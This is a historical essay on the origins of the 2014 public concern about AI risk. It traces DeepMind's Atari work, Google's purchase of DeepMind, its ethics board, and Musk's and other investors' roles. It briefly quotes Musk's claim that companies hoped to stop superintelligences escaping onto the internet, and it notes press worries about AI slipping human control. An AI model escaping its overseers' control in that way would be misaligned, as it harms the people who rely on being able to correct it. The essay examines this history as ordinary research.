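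The largest audience came in March, when Google's chief executive, Larry Page, showed a video of the program at the TED conference. In *Where's Google going next?*, Page (2014) said the same program had learned all the games in the video "with superhuman performance". One of them was a boxing game that is not in the preprint, so Google was already showing work that DeepMind had not published. The claim also sounded much stronger than the preprint's three wins out of seven. domain-b's *Google's Larry Page pushes for thinking big* (2014) repeated the claim on 20 March, while the BBC's *Ted 2014* (2014) opened with Page's ideas about medical records. TED's page lists about 2.8 million views of the talk, but these built up over many years, and the number by April 2014 is unknown.

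Before the first serious warning, the people who could have known of the Atari program were machine-learning researchers, readers of the technology and business press, those who saw or read about Page's talk, and a few investors who had seen the program privately. Hawking and his three co-authors may well have known of it, since two of them, Russell and Tegmark, followed AI closely. But their article mentions self-driving cars, a quiz-show computer and phone assistants as recent achievements, and does not mention the Atari program.

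Later sources suggest that DeepMind's Atari program stayed obscure for most of the wave of concern about AI. In September 2014, University of Tartu researchers who were trying to reproduce the program called its preprint "almost the only thing we know about the company". Their Robohub article, *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014), describes the result as a step towards AGI, though possibly a very small one. On 21 January 2015, after the open letter and Musk's gift, Mind Hacks' *pwned by a self learning ai* (2015) still called the work a "barely mentioned study". When an Oxford host introduced Hassabis (2016) before a lecture, he said that Hassabis had stayed off the front pages until Google bought his company.

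The general public, then, did not know enough about the Atari results to be alarmed by them. A smaller group did, but its members outside the field usually learned of the results through Google, and without the sale no Google executive would have shown the video at TED. This makes it difficult to treat the results and the sale as separate causes, and it weakens the claim that the published results were enough by themselves.

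The early coverage also connected the program with other worries. MIT Technology Review wondered how the first company to own a true AI would use its power, and Bengio replied that the industry's work was still far from true AI. Kopytoff quotes an analyst who says AI can be "really scary", but the surrounding examples are face-recognising glasses and advertisements that reveal an illness. Page imagined the same kind of intelligence managing people's schedules. Nobody in these articles suggests that such a program might one day escape human control.

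By the time of the *Nature* paper, the tone of press coverage had changed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence can learn Atari games from scratch, say scientists* (2015) opened with a joke about a robot uprising. A Guardian headline called the work a "first step towards true AI", as quoted in *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, a post on the website of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. The post described the work as good and solid but not a breakthrough, because video games are such a restricted setting. The results now covered 49 games, up from 7, but there had also been ten months of warnings about AI. These probably influenced coverage of the program at least as much as the program influenced them.

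### Whether steady progress could have done it

A good reply to all this is that a mood can change without any single result becoming famous. People read about better speech recognition and self-driving cars, their phones start to answer questions, and after a few years the idea of very capable machines no longer sounds absurd. Someone who ignored a warning in 2008 might take the same warning seriously in 2014 without being able to name a result that changed their mind.

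Some evidence supports this explanation. Braun noted in December 2013 that excitement about deep learning had grown over the year, and gave Google's image search and its purchase of a Toronto start-up as reasons. In Kopytoff's article, a computing specialist at Georgia Tech says computers could now solve problems that had been "intractable just a few years ago". The growth of AI coverage in the New York Times from 2009 also fits.

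TD-Gammon taught itself to play backgammon better than people. On its face, that was at least as startling as a program beating a lightly practised human at Pong, yet it set off no run of public warnings. One difference is that the Atari program, DQN, learned several games. Another is that disappointments followed TD-Gammon, while DQN arrived in the middle of a series of successes in vision and speech. If that series made the difference, steady progress is a more likely cause of the concern than any single result.

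But steady progress cannot explain why the first serious warning came in April 2014 and the headlines in late October, because error rates were also falling in 2013. It also poorly explains what some researchers said. Bengio had followed the progress as closely as anyone, and in January 2014 he was telling a reporter not to worry. Russell spoke about the danger in August 2013, after the ImageNet result of 2012 but before the Atari preprint, so deep learning may have encouraged him to speak, but the Atari program cannot have first prompted him.

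The reply is hard to disprove, since almost any statement from 2014 is compatible with a vague sense that AI was improving. Its most plausible version is that progress in deep learning made audiences readier to listen. Published research would then have played a real part in the wave of concern, but the Atari preprint would have added very little, because it was one of a long series of results and few people had read it.

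## The hiring race and Google's purchase of DeepMind as the cause

In January 2014 Google reportedly paid $400 million or more for DeepMind, which had a few dozen employees and no product on the market. Anyone could understand that price, including the great majority who could not judge the importance of the Atari preprint. According to this explanation, technology companies' spending made AI risk credible when research papers had not.

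Outsiders can reasonably treat the price a company pays for an AI lab as evidence about what it found there, because the company can inspect the work before it pays and could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. A scientist who predicts human-level AI loses little by being wrong, and may be looking for funding. If the company is buying researchers and not a product, it must expect a lot from their future work. If a second company with its own experts wants the same people, the first buyer's enthusiasm is less likely to be a whim. Someone who had heard the argument about AI risk and put it aside as a problem for the next century would then have a reason to think about it again.

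Google's leaders had talked about such ambitions for years before the company spent heavily on them by buying DeepMind. A participant in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong discussion of the sale, quotes Larry Page as saying in 2007 that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence".

Money had changed at least one expert's view of DeepMind before the sale. In 2012 Shane Legg, one of its founders, told Larry Wasserman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, that his start-up was trying to build a system that thinks. Wasserman wrote that this "sounded crazy" until Legg listed the famous billionaires who had invested, according to Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* (2014). Wasserman could judge the science far better than most newspaper readers, and the investors' names still impressed him, but they persuaded him only that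 the project was serious, not that it was dangerous.

### The race for researchers

Technology companies began competing for deep-learning researchers soon after the ImageNet result of 2012. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, the company of Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the standard method of training neural networks. Hinton joined Google part-time. In December Facebook announced at the NIPS conference that Yann LeCun would run its new laboratory. Amazon was also setting up a research group, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. In May 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's own deep-learning project.

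People in the field noticed how fast the sums were rising. In *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, Braun (2014) wrote that companies had already invested heavily in deep learning, but not at this price, and wondered whether an "AI bubble" had begun. He remembered WhizBang! Labs in the late 1990s and BIOwulf in the early 2000s, which had attracted many bright researchers with the promise of interesting work. He wrote that such companies often closed within a few years because they neglected the business side.

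Braun eventually decided that the price was probably justified by the people Google was hiring, regardless of any prospect of human-level AI. He estimated that only a few hundred people in the world had mastered these methods, and Google was getting about 50 of them at once. He thought the Atari demonstration was technically impressive but similar to what others had published, and he called it a "long shot" to say that DeepMind was closer than anyone else to solving AI.

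This is a serious problem for the argument from price, because when several rich companies need the same rare skill, its price rises even if they only want it for better photo search. Kopytoff suggested in Fortune that DeepMind could help with search results, advertisements and voice recognition, and analysts told him that better products would help Google defend its lead. Ordinary commercial competition could therefore explain the price, though it was natural for readers to take it as a sign that human-level AI was near.

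Baidu hired Ng after the Hawking article appeared, so his move cannot have prompted that first serious warning. At most, it added to a general impression of urgency before the October headlines.

### How Google bought DeepMind

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, traces the sale to June 2013, when Page approached the company. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's book, mentions that Musk may have helped prompt Google's interest by boasting to Page about his own investment in DeepMind. *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (Gannes, 2014), the Re/code report that broke the news, cited sources who said Page led the deal himself.

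Facebook also wanted the company and offered more money. Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and turned him down because Zuckerberg did not seem to regard AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. (Musk tried to buy DeepMind as well, without success.)

Reports disagree about when Facebook tried to buy DeepMind. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (2014) puts the attempt in December 2012, citing Forbes. TheDomains' *Google Acquires Artificial Intelligence Firm Deep Mind* (2014) quotes the news site The Information, whose sources described serious talks in late 2013. The later date is more likely, because people who attended the December 2013 NIPS workshop told Braun that both Google and Facebook had shown a good deal of interest in DeepMind there.

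Before Google bought DeepMind, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected the Atari program's code. The Atari results may therefore have influenced public opinion indirectly, by helping bring about a sale that made the news.

DeepMind's founders attached three conditions to the sale: the company would stay in London, nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and Google would set up an ethics and safety board. The military condition had some practical relevance, since Google had bought Boston Dynamics, a robot maker with American military contracts, only the month before. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported that DeepMind would remain in London and answer to Dean.

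The conditions of the sale are better evidence of what worried the founders than their refusal of Facebook's higher offer, because they had to ask for the conditions. Hassabis said he refused Facebook because Zuckerberg lacked conviction about AI, and a founder with no fear of AI might have refused for the same reason. The refusal therefore doesn't show that the founders gave up money for safety.

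### Why the reported price varies

Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. Gannes reported a price of $400 million on 26 January, while The Information reported more than $500 million. A source told TechCrunch, another technology site, that the price was above $400 million.

The highest figure appeared the next day in Britain. An early version of the Guardian's story gave the price as "$400m (£242m)". Thirty-five minutes later, the Guardian had changed this to "£400m ($650m)" and added a note at the end that it had corrected the price. The Independent made the same change to *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m* over about three hours, but still credited Re/code, which had reported $400m.

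One newspaper copying another and confusing the currencies could explain much of this. But the Guardian wrote that it "understands" the price to be £400 million, and newspapers usually use that word for information they obtained themselves, so the larger figure may have had an independent source.

Google's accounts allow a partial check of the price. Google (2014) reports a total of about $483 million in cash for all the acquisitions and purchases of intangible assets it completed in the first quarter of 2014, excluding Nest, a maker of thermostats. If the DeepMind deal closed in that quarter and Google paid the full price in cash at once, the price cannot have been $650 million. But the report does not name DeepMind, and Google could have completed the purchase later or paid part of the price in another form. The accounts therefore support a figure between $400 million and $500 million,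 but not conclusively.

The exact price probably made little difference to public opinion. Estimates of DeepMind's staff ranged from about 50 to 75, so Google was paying between about $5 million and $13 million per employee. There seems to have been little else to buy, since the accounts assigned $404 million of the $483 million price to goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify.

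### The ethics board

The Information was also first to report the ethics board, which it said would prevent abuse of the technology. Three days later, in the Huffington Post article *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, Bosker (2014) described it as an "AI safety and ethics review board" that would ensure the technology was "developed safely".

A company abuses AI when it uses a working system for a bad purpose, such as spying on its customers. Safety also covers harm that nobody intended, which is the kind of danger the argument about AI risk describes. Bosker's article brought the idea of unintended harm into coverage of a business deal almost three months before the Hawking article.

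DeepMind had pushed for the board, according to The Information. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled, with some hedging, that the company had considered setting one up before Google bought it, and that FHI had talked to DeepMind about safety standards. This account fits what Legg had said in public. In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel, who was asking AI researchers about the dangers of their field, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered disease close behind. He thought awareness of the danger was too low.

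Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, wrote in its February 2014 newsletter that Legg took AI risk "quite seriously" and was far from the only person at DeepMind who cared about safety. Muehlhauser added that Legg had simply written the most about it.

The press made Legg sound more certain than he was. Bosker opened with Legg's remark that human extinction would probably occur "eventually", and that technology would probably play a part. In the interview, Legg added that there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He put the chance of the first at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate. Even 5% would be a very large risk, so the shortened quotation exaggerated his confidence more than his concern.

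Kruel also asked what achievement would make Legg expect human-level AI within five years. Legg answered that it would be a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it perceived, and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari program later did the first on a small scale, but not the second. So before the Atari work existed, Legg already saw learning to play games as a sign of progress towards AGI, and was worried about where that progress might lead.

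The board got a mixed reception. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, praised Google's decision, according to the institute's *Daniel Dewey interviewed on existential risk*. A machine-learning researcher told Re/code that the idea smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was a very long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, says in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* that such a board should merely raise issues that software designers might overlook.

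Even setting up the board proved difficult. Later in 2014, Hassabis told MIT Technology Review, in remarks quoted by 9to5Google, that he was still working on it. He joked, "We're still playing Atari games currently," and added that DeepMind was on the first rungs of the ladder. The board met only once, in August 2015, and the meeting was a failure.

Hassabis nevertheless spoke of the board as still active the following spring. He said that Google would probably disclose the members' names "shortly", and that he was trying to convene a similar board shared by several companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He also said that DeepMind was "nowhere near anything we would be worried about". In October 2017 the company announced a new ethics team with six outside advisers, including Bostrom. The New York Post's *Google creates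 ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) described Bostrom as a physicist.

The board therefore did very little to make AI safer, at least in 2014 and 2015. Any influence it had on the wave of concern about AI risk came from its announcement, which would have affected newspaper readers in the same way whether or not Google intended the board to meet.

### What the press wrote in the ten days after the sale

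Most of the first reports were about business. Gannes described the purchase as largely a way to acquire talent and did not mention any danger. The report in the Lincoln Daily News covered the price, the founders and Google's growing interest in AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* explained how the purchase might improve Google's products and mentioned the ethics board only towards the end. The Conversation's *What does Google want with DeepMind?* took the price and the reported fight with Facebook as signs of a company "well worth backing", which is the inference the argument from money depends on. It then looked for clues to Google's plans in its cars, glasses and search engine.

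Some headlines joked about robots. BGR's *Google acquires AI firm* (2014) suggested that Google's robots could not take over the world until they became self-aware, and TechRadar's *Google buys AI start-up DeepMind* called them "terrifying". Both articles were otherwise ordinary business reports. The jokes were probably inspired more by films and Google's recent purchases of robot companies than by anything DeepMind had done.

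Articles discussed weapons more seriously. Several mentioned Boston Dynamics and its military contracts, and *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), on the San Francisco news site SFGate, discussed whether drones should decide whom to kill. A blogger who recommended it was pleasantly surprised that it dealt with what people might do with AI, because he had feared an article about machines in revolt, a worry he considered largely imaginary. Kopytoff wrote about privacy, and The Economist's *Machine learning* covered the threat to office jobs.

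Loss of control was a minority subject, but it was there. Out of about twenty articles and posts on the sale, at least five raised it as a real possibility:

- Bosker made it the main subject of her article.
- The Economist mentioned in a sentence that Legg had predicted AI "running amok" would be the century's biggest existential risk.
- The New York Times cited Legg's interview and its warning that AI could have bad consequences for humanity.
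- *Google & DeepMind* (2014), a post on Harvard's blog platform, quoted Legg and called for a public debate about Google's work on robots and AI.
- Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what could have worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board. They left open whether it was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity.

This rough count covers only what was easy to find, and a different selection would give a different proportion. How these writers came to the subject is more informative than how many there were. All five came to it through Legg's interview, the ethics board or both. None of them argued that AI must be dangerous because Google had paid so much for DeepMind, or because a program had learned to play Breakout.

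### Which way the influence ran

The high price Google paid for DeepMind probably persuaded some people that powerful AI was near, as the investors' names had persuaded Wasserman. But a high price is no evidence that powerful AI would be dangerous. Most of the journalists who wrote about the sale took it to mean better products, and those who wrote about extinction got the idea from DeepMind's own people.

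Other large sums committed at about the same time support this. The Independent's report on DeepMind mentions that IBM had recently pledged $1 billion to its Watson system, more than any estimate of DeepMind's price. Google agreed to pay $3.2 billion for Nest in the same month as the DeepMind deal. The coverage treated both as ordinary business news. If a large investment in AI were enough to make people fear extinction, the IBM pledge should have done so. DeepMind differed from IBM in other ways, including its secrecy and its stated aim of building general-purpose learning programs, but the most obvious difference in the articles about extinction is that one of DeepMind's founders had already warned of extinction.

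So existing concern about AI risk was part of the reason the sale drew attention to the subject. People at DeepMind were worried about AI risk before the sale and made a safety board a condition of it, which gave reporters a reason to write about the danger. If the founders had not shared this worry, Google might have paid the same price for the same researchers, and newspapers would have had little reason to look up a three-year-old interview about human extinction.

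Legg had expected concern about AI to come before a race to build it. He told Kruel in 2011 that wider awareness could be a "double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. But companies were already competing for researchers in 2013, when most of the field was not worried at all. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain that competition.

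The sale could still have been the trigger. An old worry can stay obscure until some event makes it newsworthy, and the sale was widely reported and came before the first serious warning. Hawking and his co-authors almost certainly knew about it, and they were at least thinking about competition between companies, since they mentioned an "IT arms race" in their article. To count as the trigger, the sale need only have persuaded them that it was time to write.

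Events in the weeks after the sale fit this explanation less well. The talk of extinction at the end of January came from journalists, bloggers and two professional ethicists, and no famous scientist or businessman is known to have taken it up in February or March. The Hawking article appeared eleven or twelve weeks after the sale, which is not very long for busy people who have to agree on a text. Still, even if news of the sale alarmed them, the release of *Transcendence* seems to explain the timing of their article better.

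## Private access to DeepMind as the cause: Musk, Thiel and Tallinn

DeepMind's investors, including Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, were among the few outsiders who saw its work first-hand before Google bought it. According to this explanation, something the three men saw or heard there alarmed them and led them to warn others about AI risk.

Private access to DeepMind is the strongest form of the claim that progress in AI set off the wave of concern. Only a handful of people needed to know about the Atari program, so it does not matter that newspaper readers had barely heard of it. Private access also explains why Musk was more worried about AI in 2014 than many of the researchers building it. He may have known something they could not learn from published papers. An investor could have seen results well before DeepMind posted its preprint in December 2013.

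### Musk's comment on Edge

The best evidence is Musk's comment, which appeared on the website Edge in November 2014 and soon disappeared. He wrote that AI was progressing "incredibly fast", and that he did not mean narrow AI, the kind built for a single task. He said the pace was close to exponential and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast it was. This was the basis for his warning of serious danger within five years, or ten at most.

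In the less well-known remainder of the comment, Musk wrote that he was not crying wolf about something he did not understand, and that he was not alone in worrying. According to the copy in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, he said that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety". He wrote that they believed they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet, but that this "remains to be seen". He also wrote, in a sentence missing from this copy, that he had raised the issue only in "recent months".

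Musk's spokespeople told reporters that he had meant to email the text to John Brockman, the founder of Edge, and had not written it for publication, International Business Times UK reported. That makes it better evidence than a speech, since he apparently wasn't seeking publicity. He wrote it at the time and named DeepMind as the source of his knowledge, and no other statement from 2014 supports this explanation as strongly.

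In his November comment, Musk did not say what his exposure to DeepMind had shown him. He described exponential growth without naming the quantity that was growing, such as a score or an error rate, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out. Another asked whether something was going on at DeepMind that outsiders did not know about. The reply mentioned the Neural Turing Machine and the work on reinforcement learning, both of which DeepMind had published. A third guessed that Musk had been talking to Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder who expected AGI relatively soon. If so, Musk was passing on Legg's forecast rather than reporting a result. The comment also explains why Musk thought in November that the danger was close, but he may have had a different reason for first speaking about it in the spring.

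Two later emails suggest that he meant what he wrote. In February 2016 Musk told colleagues at OpenAI that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, a PC Gamer article about documents from his lawsuit against OpenAI. In another email that month, which OpenAI (2024) published, he wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% in two to three years but would probably pass 10%.

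Musk wrote both emails after the news of AlphaGo's first victory over a professional, so they aren't evidence of what he believed in 2014. He also had a reason to rate competitors highly, since he wanted OpenAI's staff to feel urgency, and he wrote in one of the emails that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. But he used much the same language in private as in public, so he probably didn't invent the fear for an audience.

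### How Thiel and Tallinn came to invest

DeepMind's founders met their first large investor, Thiel, through people who were already worried about AI. Few investors were interested in AGI in 2010. Legg took Hassabis to MIRI's conference, the Singularity Summit, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

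*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), describes what followed at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under 14, knew that Thiel loved the game. He told the reporters that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and had planned to use chess to get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

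DeepMind had no results to show at that point, so results cannot have drawn Thiel in. Nothing he saw over the next two years seems to have frightened him either. According to *Book review*, the LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's book, he had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understands the first reason but calls the second "bizarre" for 2012. That reason makes more sense for an investor who had liked the company partly because almost nobody else believed in it.

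Someone who had seen signs of a dangerous breakthrough would have had good reason to stay involved. Thiel may have had other ways to stay informed, and a high price can deter even a worried investor. But the reasons he gave concern the price and the fashion for AI, and none of the main warnings of 2014 came from him.

Tallinn's investment fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, which was worth between $4 million and $6.5 million at the prices reported for the sale. Some accounts describe him as one of DeepMind's original backers, but he has corrected this himself, saying that his fund did not take part in the first round.

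Tallinn gave no dates for those rounds, so his correction alone does not show whether he was worried before he invested. Other evidence suggests that what he saw at DeepMind made little difference. He was already giving money and lending his name to the cause when he helped to announce CSER, a year before the Atari preprint, and he continued to do so in 2014 with no apparent sudden change in behaviour.

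Thiel's and Tallinn's histories point to a problem with the explanation. People who take AGI seriously are more likely than others to invest in a company trying to build it and to worry about its dangers. DeepMind's investors would therefore have tended to worry about AI risk even if they had learned nothing from the company.

### The conversation about Mars

Musk is the only investor who clearly changed his mind because of someone at DeepMind. He met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference held by Thiel's investment fund, which had also invested in SpaceX. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory, where Musk told him over lunch that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth, such as a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines might be one of those disasters, and that they could follow people to Mars.

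Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, writes in *The control key* that Musk sat in silence for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. Metz and colleagues also say that the danger was new to him. The Ringer's report on Musk's trial testimony quotes Mallaby's version, in which the men had been arguing about whether space travel or AGI was the more important mission, and Musk came away thinking that AI might matter more.

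These three accounts differ in small ways but agree on the main point, although they probably all come from Musk and Hassabis themselves. In all three, Hassabis gives Musk a fairly old argument and doesn't show him a program or describe an experiment. DeepMind's founders had been close to Yudkowsky's circle since at least 2010, and Legg had discussed human extinction with an interviewer in 2011. By 2012 the argument had spread from a small group of writers to an AI company, and from there to Musk.

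Musk may well have taken the warning more seriously because Hassabis was trying to build the machine he was warning about. Musk might have dismissed the same remark from a philosopher. DeepMind's existence may therefore have contributed to Musk's concern even if none of its results did.

Musk's explanation from 2014 fits this account. On CNBC that June, he mentioned the *Terminator* films and said there were "some scary outcomes" that people should try to avoid, as Fortune later reported. In the same appearance, he said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, so his worry probably came before anything he learned as an investor.

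Larry Page is a useful comparison because he also saw the Atari program. Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind demonstrated it to him and that "he wanted in". The table lists what each of the four men is known to have thought and done.

| Person | Access to DeepMind | Earlier views on AI | What he did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Investor from 2010 | Knew Yudkowsky | Declined to invest more by late 2012; continued to support MIRI |
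| Jaan Tallinn | Investor from the second round | Probably worried already | Continued to fund MIRI and CSER |
| Elon Musk | Investor from 2012 | No known concern before he met Hassabis | Tried to buy DeepMind; warned the public from 2014 |
| Larry Page | Saw the Atari program before the sale | Keen to build AI since at least 2007 | Bought DeepMind; praised the program at TED |

What each of the four men already believed about AI predicts his reaction better than how much of DeepMind's work he had seen, though four cases are too few to prove much. If seeing the work up close were enough to alarm anyone, Page should have been alarmed, and Thiel should have wanted either to stay involved or to warn others.

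### Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind

Musk told Page about DeepMind a few weeks after talking with Hassabis, according to Isaacson. Musk and Page were old friends, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. Musk brought up the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night conversations, but Page dismissed the dangers.

Isaacson's account seems to conflict with the Edge comment. If Musk had been pressing the subject on Page since 2012, he had raised it long before "recent months". He may have meant only that he had not raised it in public before then. The people Isaacson interviewed may also have remembered the early conversations as more intense than they were, since they all knew by then how the friendship had ended.

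Musk was dismayed to hear at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to arrange their own purchase, and that Musk told Hassabis "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Mallaby dates the bid to early 2014. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, the Spectator's review of Mallaby's book, describes a bidding war between Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders.

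According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis mainly wanted enough computing power, and Google could credibly promise it. It looked doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel.

The bid shows that Musk considered DeepMind very important before he gave any public warning. His motives are less clear. He may have wanted to keep the technology out of careless hands, or he may have expected it to make a fortune. Mallaby writes that Musk wanted to buy the company "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". He adds that Musk stayed bitter for at least a year and called Hassabis an evil genius, on the grounds that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

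The sale ended Musk's investment in DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that he made a profit but was unhappy about the sale. He had broken his own informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, and now he had no say in what DeepMind did. He kept some contact with the company, since its ethics board held its only meeting at SpaceX in August 2015.

### When Page called Musk a "speciesist"

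The best-known episode is a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley. Page said that digital minds would be the next stage of evolution, and that it would not matter if they replaced people. When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

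Whether the quarrel could have influenced the warnings of 2014 depends on its date, and the sources disagree:

- Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015, at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday. Two of the people they interviewed had been there.
- Musk's testimony in April 2026 also placed it in 2015, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.
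- Isaacson puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013 and treats it as the reason why the news of Google's plans dismayed him so much.

The later date is much more likely. Metz and colleagues relied on witnesses, and they place the party in a sequence of events that other records support. A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups, and in December they launched OpenAI. Business Insider (2023) gives the same date but took it from the Times, so it is not independent evidence.

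Other evidence from outside the lawsuit confirms that Page held these views, but not when the conversation took place. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes Page arguing passionately that digital life was a desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay that dates the conversation to 2017, but the book came out that year, so the essayist probably confused the two dates.

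Isaacson may have merged two arguments into one. Musk and Page had apparently been disagreeing about AI since 2012, and they could easily have also argued at a party in 2013. Musk was worried about Google before July 2015. Ashlee Vance's biography of him had been published by then, and a New York Times review of it, quoted in Afflictor's *He Rents Castles And Sumo Wrestlers For His Parties*, mentions his fear that Google was building robots that might accidentally destroy mankind.

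The insult therefore came more than a year after the first serious warning and about six months after Musk's $10 million gift. It may help explain why he co-founded OpenAI, but it cannot explain anything he said in 2014. The longer disagreement with Page could have played a part, because it would have given Musk a reason to care who owned DeepMind, regardless of how good its programs were.

### How far to trust the testimony

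Musk gave his fullest account of these years in three days of sworn testimony at the trial of his lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and others, which opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its purpose as a charity and sought more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft.

Musk told the jury that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. He said he then looked for "the opposite of Google" and settled on an open-source non-profit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also said he had long been concerned about AI, and he compared a superintelligent computer to a very clever child, whom parents can raise with good values but cannot control as an adult.

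This story helped Musk's case, because if he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity from a profit-seeking company, turning it into one looked like a betrayal. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was meant to hold it back and help xAI, the competitor Musk started in 2023, PBS News reported. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested in cross-examination that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge of the technology, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

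Musk also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt questioned this too, asking whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety.

Musk has also given different explanations for the end of his friendship with Page. He once called the insult "the last straw", and Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party. But when lawyers questioned him in September 2025, before the trial, he said that the friendship ended because he had recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google. According to PC Gamer's account of that testimony, Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever agreed to join OpenAI. Both events may have damaged the friendship.

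The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported in May. Its verdict concerned Musk's legal claims and does not show that his fear of Google was false. In July, after losing the case, he repeated to the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total hold on AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

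Musk's testimony is less useful for explaining the 2014 warnings than its fame suggests, because it is mostly about why he founded a company at the end of 2015. His remark on CNBC and his message to Edge are shorter and vaguer, but he made them in 2014, when he wasn't trying to win a lawsuit.

### What made Musk worry and what made him speak

About two years passed between the conversation in the SpaceX canteen and Musk's first serious public warning, on CNBC in June 2014. Whatever alarmed him in 2012 did not by itself make him speak out. Several things happened in between:

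- **2012:** Musk talks to Hassabis, invests in DeepMind and begins to argue with Page about AI.
- **June 2013:** Page approaches DeepMind about a sale.
- **December 2013:** DeepMind posts the Atari preprint. At about the same time, Musk learns of Google's plans and tries to buy the company himself.
- **January 2014:** News of the sale breaks.
- **April 2014:** Hawking and his co-authors publish their article.

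New results are one possible reason for the change. As an investor, Musk could have watched the Atari program improve during 2013, and the Edge comment shows that he was impressed by DeepMind's pace. Yet no account of these years describes a demonstration that frightened him. Isaacson, Mallaby and the New York Times reporters all had access to people who were there, and all chose the conversation about Mars as the turning point. If they had heard of a frightening demonstration, they would probably have reported it, since it would have made at least as good a story.

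Musk's loss of influence over DeepMind fits the dates better. Until January 2014 he could act on his worry privately, by questioning the founders, arguing with Page or trying to buy the company. Then his own bid failed and the sale to Google ended his stake. Losing that influence may well have led him to take his worry to the public.

If so, the sale mattered mainly because DeepMind's programs now belonged to a friend of Musk's who did not share his fears, rather than because AI had become more capable. The same dates also fit Savitt's less flattering view that Musk began to warn people about AI after he had failed to get control of it. Wounded pride could have affected when he spoke and how harshly, but it can't have caused a worry that he had already acted on in 2012.

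One difficulty with giving the sale this role is that Musk is not known to have said it made him speak out. Another is that he gave the AI companies some credit for their work on safety in the message to Edge, when we might expect someone driven mainly by distrust of Google to attack that work.

Chance probably also played a part. Musk made his CNBC remarks when the hosts asked about his investments, and he talked about demons when an audience member at MIT asked about AI. On CNBC he could not say which dangers anyone could do something about, which suggests he was not starting a planned campaign. By August he was recommending Bostrom's book on Twitter, and his public statements became sharper after he came across it. The tweet refers to the book and, unlike the Edge comment, does not mention DeepMind.

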